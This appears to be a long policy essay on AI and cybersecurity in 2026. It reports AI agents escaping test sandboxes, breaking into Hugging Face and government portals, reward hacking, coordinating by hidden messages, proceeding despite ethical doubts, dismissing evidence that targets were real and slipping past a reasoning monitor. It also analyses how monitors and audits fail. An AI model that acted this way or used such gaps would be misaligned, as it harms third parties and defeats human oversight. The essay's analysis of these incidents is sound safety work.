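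On 2 December, before the public knew why, the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their own switch. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). The confirmation matters because the details are secret and outsiders cannot check the result themselves. A hospital in a country that received no briefing has only the general advice to move to the newer standards.

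None of the three American state laws on incident reporting covers a mathematical discovery, so those laws did not require the companies to tell anyone. The companies chose to tell the government first, which gave officials time to protect important networks. It also gave an intelligence agency advance knowledge of weaknesses it could use to read other people's messages.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The joint statement announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more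 cryptography, not less*, Goldwasser (2026), a leading cryptographer, argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies.

Having defenders continue the research while keeping the methods secret looks better than a pause, provided that the companies can protect their findings from theft and that governments tell other countries enough for them to act. Continuing carries the risk that each new attack could leak before anyone has replaced the algorithm. But the replacement takes years, and if two companies pause, their rivals may catch up within months.

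### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Anthropic hopes that AI will give defenders a permanent advantage. This is plausible because developers can scan a program before they sell it, often with better access to the code than an attacker has. They also need to write a patch only once to protect everyone who installs it, and a mathematical proof can rule out some flaws permanently.

But the advantage depends on people installing the patches. Suppose a hospital's software has 100 flaws, and a criminal's model has an independent 5% chance of finding each one.

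| What the defenders have done | Flaws still open at the hospital | Chance the criminal finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 99% |
| Patched 90 flaws; the hospital installs half the patches | 55 | 94% |
| Patched 90 flaws; the hospital installs every patch | 10 | 40% |

In the middle row, the developers have done nearly all their work, but the hospital is hardly safer. It may even be worse off, because an attacker can learn from a patch where the flaw was. Google's researchers think criminals may be using AI to compare patched and unpatched versions of a program and attack those who haven't updated. They counted 141 vulnerabilities disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. AI is probably not the only cause of the increase, but we would expect a decrease if defenders had an established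 advantage.

For now the benefits go mainly to organisations like Mozilla and Microsoft, which have engineers to check and fix their own code. Volunteer maintainers and small organisations that run the software get more reports and patches but no extra staff to deal with them. In August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. They listed hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Some signatories sell both AI models and security products, so they may benefit from the warning, but government agencies had given much the same warning in June.

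A utility that can't install every patch in time can adopt protections that don't depend on any single patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping full activity logs. The chlorine limiter is another such protection, since it works against an intruder as well as a faulty agent. Governments could help by funding maintainers and giving small operators access to engineers. This would probably help the hospital in the table more than another 10,000 findings would.

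## May to October 2026: AI agents break into real systems

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their own AI agents had entered other people's systems without permission. No criminal had sent the agents, and most of the intrusions happened while the companies were training or testing them.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release could exploit software flaws. Agents running on these models worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. Some of the exercises were impossible, and the agents got online to look for the answers. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's live systems, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according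 to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

Engineers call this reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI had a sandbox and monitoring tools to prevent agents from reaching the internet without permission, and its staff had several warnings.

| Date | Warning | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet against the rules | The messages continued |
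| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network | On-call staff advised that the test could go on |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline, closed the known gaps and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A tool flagged unusual activity linked to the same kind of test | Stopped the tests and traced the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

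By then Hugging Face had caught the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and the company used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July it told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents might be involved, and it told the public a day later.

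The tests ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts around its public products. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring for customers, though the figure is OpenAI's own.

### Government websites in Australia and the United States

On 18 June, an OpenAI research agent looking up Australian healthcare costs entered parts of a Medicare statistics portal that the government says were not public. OpenAI notified the agency responsible, Services Australia, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*. The portal offers statistics to anyone, but its access controls should have kept visitors out of everything else.

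OpenAI says the agent reached only aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it had also written files to a government server. Investigators were still checking this when Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) compared the two accounts. Neither side had found evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay in notifying Australia. The government then took two more weeks to tell the public, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts to show further delays within the government.

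The American cases were milder. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report. Agents searching for Education Department data found developer keys, which are codes that programmers use to request information, but collected only public material. Other agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked to. OpenAI warned the agencies. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the department found no sign of any effect.

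By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour on a dedicated page. In one that it classed as critical, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The question of whether this was ethical came up repeatedly in the agent's written reasoning, but the agent went ahead anyway. A second AI model, which graded the agent's answers, marked some of them correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspects that such graders teach agents to cheat, because an agent that cheats unnoticed is still rewarded and becomes more likely to cheat again.

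### Anthropic's four cases, and others

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own test records. On 30 July it reported three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and in August it found a fourth. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises from the same outside supplier. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error in the exercises had left the connection open.

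| Model | What it did in real systems | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept describing them as simulated, against strong evidence |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
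| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated outsiders | Concluded that it was in a copy of the internet, and stopped when it saw its mistake |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has studied this case less closely |

In July Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models. It withdrew that description in September, after its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 record with clearer signs that the systems were real, and found that the model mostly carried on. Anthropic now attributes the attacks to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It also admits that it relied too heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. The revision is to Anthropic's credit, and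 it is a reason to treat any company's first account of an incident as provisional. METR has agreed to investigate all four cases independently, with access to staff as well as records.

Anthropic then checked whether its newer safeguards would have caught the attacks. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught this behaviour, but a separate monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's mistaken reasoning that nothing was real. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

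Other developers had similar problems. Meta reported escapes from its test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), and CNN reported that one of Meta's models had hacked another company. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Axios also counts 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's July tests, most of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, so a sealed network alone would not solve the problem for tests that need internet access.

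### Where the risk process failed

The companies had identified some of the dangers, which is the first step in risk management. OpenAI's engineers knew that an agent might try to get online, and Anthropic had described milder recklessness in reports on earlier models. But OpenAI's incident responders did not grasp the importance of agents passing messages to one another, and Anthropic had never tested a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits.

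The safeguards also depended on one another. Many of OpenAI's tests used the same internal service, so a weakness there weakened the isolation of all of them. Anthropic's reasoning monitor relied on an account written by the agent it was checking. The chlorine limiter at the imaginary waterworks needs its own sensor for the same reason. OpenAI now recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each security objective, a principle nuclear engineers have known for decades.

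Monitoring was the weakest step, and the slow detection made the reports late.

| Case | When it happened | What the developer did, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Told Hugging Face on 20 July | 7 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Told the Australian agency on 10 September | 84 days |
| Agent spends cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers had not provided | 26 June | Discovered it in September | More than two months |
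| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Discovered it in August | About seven months |

The delay was shortest in the case where the victim noticed first and went public. A legal deadline such as California's 15 days would not have shortened the longest delays, because it starts only when the developer discovers the incident. The American state laws would not have covered these events anyway, as Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026).

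### The cases nobody reported

These are only the incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed. In early September, outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not told the public (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). It then adopted a voluntary framework for disclosing unauthorised actions, attempts to avoid oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems (Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*).

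A developer that searches harder for incidents will also look worse, because a company that never examines its records will have none to list. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of agents' misbehaviour, includes 24 incidents from public documents, of which 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference doesn't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often, since it may only mean that Anthropic publishes more.

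The cases also don't show how often such incidents happen. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident. Its second covered 481 million and found no others as serious. Calculating a rate from all 481 million would be misleading, because only 9.2 million of them contained possible signs of internet access. To learn from such cases, investigators also need details such as the instructions the agent received. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan argued in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that existing reporting processes were not good enough for this.

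### OpenAI stops its own work twice

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold, as it explained in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Before the breach, OpenAI had mainly monitored the work it thought riskiest and had not covered every test. Its new monitoring system covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing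 as the work it monitors.

On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI described these measures, another research model escaped a restricted training environment and a kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused the training of its latest models on 25 September and said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards. Anthropic had paused some of its training a few weeks earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

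On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model had done badly in alignment tests. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that it was more deceptive than earlier models and more inclined to exceed its instructions. This is a rare public example of test results changing a company's release plans, and some evidence that internal testing can work.

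Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. OpenAI chose the tests, the pass mark and the length of both pauses. If it had released GPT-6.1 Astra with the same results, outsiders might never have known how close the decision was. The argument is hard to answer, although a public body would need much of OpenAI's technical knowledge to decide better.

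### Who pays when an agent does the damage

A company that stops its own work prevents some future harm but does not compensate anyone for past harm. Liability law can require compensation on three main grounds.

Under negligence, an injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test in 1947, under which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a developer could pay $1 million a year to have outsiders check that its test networks are sealed. Without the check, there is a 5% chance each year of a break-in that costs others $40 million:

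0.05 × $40 million = $2 million

The check costs less than $2 million, so a developer that skips it is negligent. Under the British ALARP test, a developer might have to pay for the check even if it cost $3 million.

Under strict liability, a company must pay for the damage it causes, however careful it was. Courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. A court or legislature could extend it to tests of an AI model's hacking skills.

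Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, such as one with an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. Lawyers have long argued over whether software counts as a product. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024, it does. But product liability is hard to apply to the 2026 incidents, because OpenAI never sold the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so the model was not a product on the market.

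Fault is hard to assign when an agent acts on its own, because nobody chose the harmful act. A court can ask what a human hacker intended, but with an agent it has to look for a careless decision that someone else made earlier, and there may be several. In Anthropic's cases, the supplier built the exercises, Anthropic ran them without its usual safeguards, and Claude ignored evidence that its targets were real. The supplier could blame the model, and Anthropic could blame the configuration. A company can also argue that it could not have foreseen what the agent would do, but that argument gets weaker with each incident. It would be especially weak for a company whose staff had seen warning signs six weeks earlier.

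Insurers can turn this uncertain liability into a yearly cost. An insurer might offer a developer a lower premium for sealing its test networks, refuse to cover one that doesn't, cap the payout or exclude damage by AI. A cautious insurer could inspect safeguards before any regulator has the power to. But insurers set prices from past claims, and agents have produced few. They also rely on customers not all having losses at once. With 10,000 unrelated customers who each have a 1% chance of a loss in a given year, an insurer can expect about 100 claims. If all 10,000 use the same model, a single fault could produce 10,000 claims in a week.

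### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face breach. In a complaint dated 29 September, it alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly entering Hugging Face's systems, or causing someone to enter them, without permission. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST also relies on a California law in force since January. Under that law, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

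The new law removes the easiest defence, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". OpenAI can answer that it learned of the break-in only a week after it ended. LASST could reply that OpenAI had known since May that its agents were getting online against the rules, although that does not show OpenAI knew they would attack Hugging Face. OpenAI might also object that LASST was not the victim, since the law on autonomy refers to harm "to the plaintiff". Hugging Face's chief executive has said he believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. A ruling for LASST would give every developer that tests hacking skills a legal reason to treat early warnings as urgent.

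### Liability as a deterrent

The case for liability is that it gives a developer a reason to be careful without requiring a regulator to know which precautions are best. If OpenAI expects to pay for whatever its agents break, its engineers, who know more about their sandbox than any official, will look for the cheapest way to prevent the damage. A lawsuit can also reveal internal documents that a company would never publish. This is a good argument for break-ins of the size seen in 2026, which a large developer could easily afford to pay for.

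A developer that publishes its incidents, as OpenAI did with its 19 cases, gives evidence to people who might sue it. If legislators limited the use of such reports in court, victims would find it harder to prove their claims.

The deterrent fails when the harm exceeds what the company could pay. For example, a developer might be worth $50 billion and have agents with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion catastrophe.

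| | Calculation | Amount a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to the public | $500 billion × 0.001 | $500 million |
| Most that the developer can expect to pay | $50 billion × 0.001 | $50 million |

Society would gain from precautions costing up to $500 million a year if they removed the danger. A developer concerned only about lawsuits would have reason to spend just $50 million, because it would go bankrupt before covering all the harm and the victims would bear the rest. Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear power, and they require operators to carry insurance. The United States also makes all operators contribute if one has an accident that exceeds its own coverage. A similar shared fund would give AI developers a reason to monitor one another's safety, but it would pay out only after a catastrophe.

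## September to December 2026: audits, approval before release and the power to stop

President Trump hopes that AI developers will watch one another without any such fund. On 29 September 2026, after meeting their leaders at the White House, he announced that several companies had signed a safety agreement. "They're really going to be policing each other," he said (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

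### The White House accord

News reports use two titles for the agreement. The document the companies signed is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes much of the text. Trump published the same document as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", as Hiscott and Hendrycks note in *AISN #83* (2026). It has one page of text and one of signatures. The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which made the White House promises of 2023, did not sign.

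Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits". The accord set no dates for them, but the White House published some dates in early December. Stan (2026) lists these in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | What the company promises | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' abilities and alignment in training and use, and make sure they don't break into other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
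| Internal review team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults | Form the team by 31 December |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have an independent body assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December; no date for finishing the work |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and see that managers fix the faults | Aim to meet by 31 January |

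If an agent escaped from a test network, the layers would work roughly like this. A monitoring tool, part of the first layer, should raise an alarm. The review team should already have checked that the alarm reaches someone who can stop the test. The auditor should have tested the alarm independently, and if it failed, the directors should have asked why and made the managers repair it. Several of the summer's break-ins involved a failure that one of these checks might have caught.

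The accord also requires a company to fix problems found in testing, which improves on the 2023 promises because they didn't cover how to respond to a bad result. But none of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must delay a release or stop training, so a company could keep its promise by fixing a fault slowly while training continued.

There is also no penalty for breaking the promises, which Trump called "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that when Trump listed the agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but left out the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can sue a company whose public promises mislead its customers, which is probably the easiest way to give a voluntary promise some legal force.

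The signatories disagree with the White House about what comes next. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also called it a start. The accord's text is compatible with either view, since it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time and that the companies will carry them out whether or not anyone requires it.

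Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In October it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Its December deadlines are more useful than the warning because, from 1 January, anyone can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company with no answer will have visibly missed a date it agreed to. However, a company can still meet the deadline by signing a contract as late as 31 December.

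### What a credible audit needs

The value of an audit depends on the auditor's criteria. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a developer designs a monitor to check one in five of its agents' runs, the monitor passes as long as it reliably does so, even though the other four go unchecked. A more demanding auditor would assess how well the monitor prevents harm, including what share of break-ins it would catch and how quickly. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, so common criteria may follow. Until then, six auditors could apply six different standards, and readers could not compare the results.

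The auditor also needs access to raw records, staff and the systems themselves. Written policies would have told an auditor very little about the summer's incidents, since OpenAI had monitoring tools and Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it had no internet connection. Reading a small sample of records is not much better. If one run in 10,000 contains a break-in, an auditor who reads 1,000 runs chosen at random has about a 10% chance of finding one:

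1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

The auditor would have to read about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding misbehaviour. The practical alternatives are to search all the records with software, or to plant misbehaviour and see whether the company notices. METR took the second approach in an outside review published in October 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which found gaps in how OpenAI monitors its own agents.

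Independence is harder to arrange, because the company chooses and pays the auditor. Financial auditing has the same problem. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work, and it approved accounts that hid large debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect audit firms. Nobody inspects AI auditors, and the six companies are all hiring at once from a small pool of people who can test a frontier model. Many of those people used to work for one of the companies or hope to. A public body could assign auditors to companies, or at least require each company to change its auditor every few years.

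Finally, someone outside the company has to see the audit's results. The accord's stated aim is to give customers and the public confidence, but in its four layers the reports go to the board. A hospital that rents a model might learn only that an audit took place. Companies have good reasons to withhold some findings, since a detailed account of a weakness in a monitoring system would help an attacker, or an AI agent that read it. But they could publish the criteria, the scope of the auditor's access, the number and severity of the faults, and the date they fixed each one. Illinois will require a redacted public report from 2028.

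Without publication, the directors are the only check on the managers. But directors have a duty to the company's shareholders, who may lose money if a release is late. At Enron, a committee of independent directors much like the one in the accord oversaw the accounts and did not prevent the accounting fraud.

### The bills in Congress

Legislation could set the criteria and the penalties. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Eleven cleared committee in the House over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

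By early December, three proposals had gone further than the rest. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block a dangerous model.

| Proposal | Who tests | When | Who may block a release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
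| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors, under a system that the Commerce regulator sets up | Through continuing assessments | The government | House bill from July, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | The Commerce regulator's evaluation system | Before release | The government, because a developer needs its approval first | Senate bill, new |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | While the companies develop their models; most measures would start after 18 months | The government, which could also limit how fast abilities grow | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer |

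Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have another bill, which would create an AI Safety Board.

The FRONTIER Act shows how quickly opinion in Congress has moved. In June, two of its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The bill that they and others introduced on 23 July still aimed at uniform national standards, with duties that depend on a developer's size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Now none of the three leading proposals would override a stronger state law, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift.

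The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also have closed a gap in the state laws. It lists "loss of control of such model" and unauthorised access to a model's weights as critical incidents, even if nobody dies or is injured. The imaginary case in which an agent copied a retailer's customer records might therefore be reportable.

The revised FRONTIER Act still sets no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator would have to judge models without a legal definition of "safe enough". The SAFE AI Act, the most ambitious of the three, would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Such a rule would have settled several of the arguments about the Hugging Face breach. However, its start date is 18 months away, which is a long time in this field.

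Any of these bills faces a president who opposes new federal rules. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap and says Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technology had made an earlier House task force's recommendations obsolete and that agreement was "elusive".

### Self-regulation

Supporters of the accord can point to its speed. The companies signed it about ten weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and if they keep to the timetable, they will have auditors within three months of signing. Congress had spent most of the year without bringing a frontier bill to a vote. Trump made a different argument, telling reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", because they are so complex. He also thinks self-interest will help restrain companies, since a company that causes a disaster may not survive it.

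In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, but acknowledges that it leaves questions open. One precedent for such a standard is the inspection institute that American nuclear operators founded after Three Mile Island. Its engineers still visit and grade every plant, and they can be frank because they are colleagues. But the operators also answer to a federal regulator that can shut a reactor down, which gives them a strong reason to take the grades seriously. AI developers have adopted similar inspections but have no such regulator.

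Events in 2026 also give reason not to rely on companies' self-interest. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings about security months before the company's models broke into other systems. The executives presumably knew that a disaster would be very bad for OpenAI, but people in a hurry tend to underestimate a danger that hasn't yet hurt them.

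### Compulsory testing

Under compulsory testing, a developer must let the government or an approved outsider examine a model. In June, OpenAI proposed mandatory federal evaluations of the most capable models before release, but argued that regulators should not decide whether a company may release them, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). Under this proposal, companies could not refuse testing, but officials who found that a model helps people attack hospitals would have no power to keep it off the market.

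Microsoft goes further in *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026). It wants mandatory government tests of the models that define the frontier before their release, and independent assessments by qualified third parties. It also wants governments to pass a law now that lets them tighten the rules in steps. At first they could demand more information, tests and safeguards. If the danger grew, they could set conditions on how a company deploys a model, and eventually restrict its access to computing power. An official whose only option is a total ban will hesitate to use it on uncertain evidence, so smaller measures would probably be used more often.

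Microsoft also proposes limits on AI that improves itself without meaningful human oversight. It wants the most consequential systems to have a "safety brake", controlled by someone outside the system, that can pause them or cut them off. It would separate mandatory reports of serious incidents from the protected sharing of near misses, which the American state laws hardly cover. Microsoft has an interest in these proposals because it sells AI services and computing power and has the staff to meet demanding rules. It also did not sign the accord. Still, when a large developer asks for compulsory tests, it is harder to argue that they would cripple the industry.

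In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and more than a dozen other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked for safety standards set and enforced by the government, and for mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). They argued that when transparency is voluntary, companies disclose only what they choose to. This objection applies to the accord signed two weeks later, under which each company picks the auditor and decides what the auditor may see.

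Compulsory testing would also fill one of the ten gaps that British MPs listed in *Guardrails for growth*, their committee report of 18 November. Parliament could bar developers from selling a model in Britain unless they give testers access to it. An American developer might respond by releasing its best model later in Britain than elsewhere, so the rule would work better if several countries adopted it together and accepted one another's test results.

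### Approval, as for medicines

Under an approval system, a developer can't release a model until a regulator agrees. The MONITOR Act would create such a system. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In August the White House and developers agreed on a voluntary framework for vetting models before release.

The best argument for requiring approval before release comes from the history of medicines. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law then let the company start selling after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, the official reviewing the application, found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60-day period. Meanwhile doctors elsewhere discovered that the drug caused severe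 birth defects. More than 10,000 babies were affected worldwide, very few of them American. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a company must now wait for the agency's approval before selling a new drug.

The default matters just as much for AI. An overworked regulator will let most models through if they go on sale automatically when its time runs out. If the developer must wait for a decision, the delay hurts the company and its customers, so the company has a reason to send complete evidence the first time.

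But a medicine is easier to judge than a model. A pill has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy, whereas a model's abilities change when someone gives it new tools or another round of training. Regulators would have to decide which updates need a fresh approval. They would also make mistakes in both directions. Suppose that developers submit 20 models a year, one of them dangerous, and that the tests catch 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. On average the tests flag this many models a year:

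(1 × 0.9) + (19 × 0.1) = 2.8

Only about a third of the flagged models are dangerous, so a flag should lead to more tests before anyone refuses a release. Even with those tests, the regulator will sometimes hold back a safe model that would have helped people.

A larger problem is that approval before release comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a regulator who controlled only releases would have had no say over it. Medicines law also requires a company to get permission before it first tests a new drug on people. The equivalent for AI would be requiring permission to run a dangerous test or to use a powerful new model inside the company. The draft SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside companies, where they could see such tests and internal use, so it fits the incidents of 2026 better than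 a licence to release would.

### Expertise

Trump's point about complexity is a serious objection to letting regulators decide. The EU's AI Office is already short of staff, and developers can pay good engineers much more than governments can. A regulator that doesn't understand a model may approve it because the paperwork looks complete.

Self-regulation only partly avoids this problem, because outside auditors also need experts, as do the directors who read their reports. Microsoft says governments have reason to test because they have sensitive data, and suggests that they build on the industry's existing methods while keeping control of the requirements and final decisions. Compulsory testing is the easiest of the public options to staff, because officials can hire outside laboratories for much of the work. An approval system requires people who can defend a refusal in court against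 a company with far more lawyers.

### Capture by large firms

The vetting framework of August 2026 made many people suspect what economists call capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the White House had decided not to publish the framework and that only a select group of companies would know the details. Smaller developers were unhappy, according to the headline of Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). They could hardly prepare for tests they had not seen. On 9 September a coalition sent Trump a letter, published by ARI (2026), asking him to release the text.

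Large firms also help to write the laws. OpenAI published its blueprint in the same week that its chief executive met congressional leaders, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Anthropic circulated a draft bill, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. This is one journalist's reading, though safety advocates widely shared it. A company can ask for regulation in general while opposing the parts that would bind it.

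Approval is the measure most exposed to a second kind of capture, in which the rules keep competitors out. If an application cost $20 million to prepare, a developer with yearly revenue of $30 billion would spend less than 0.1% of it on the application, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. Duties that depend on a developer's size, as in the FRONTIER Act, reduce this problem. Self-regulation does not prevent capture, because it leaves the largest companies to write all the rules, and they can do so in private meetings.

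### Foreign competition

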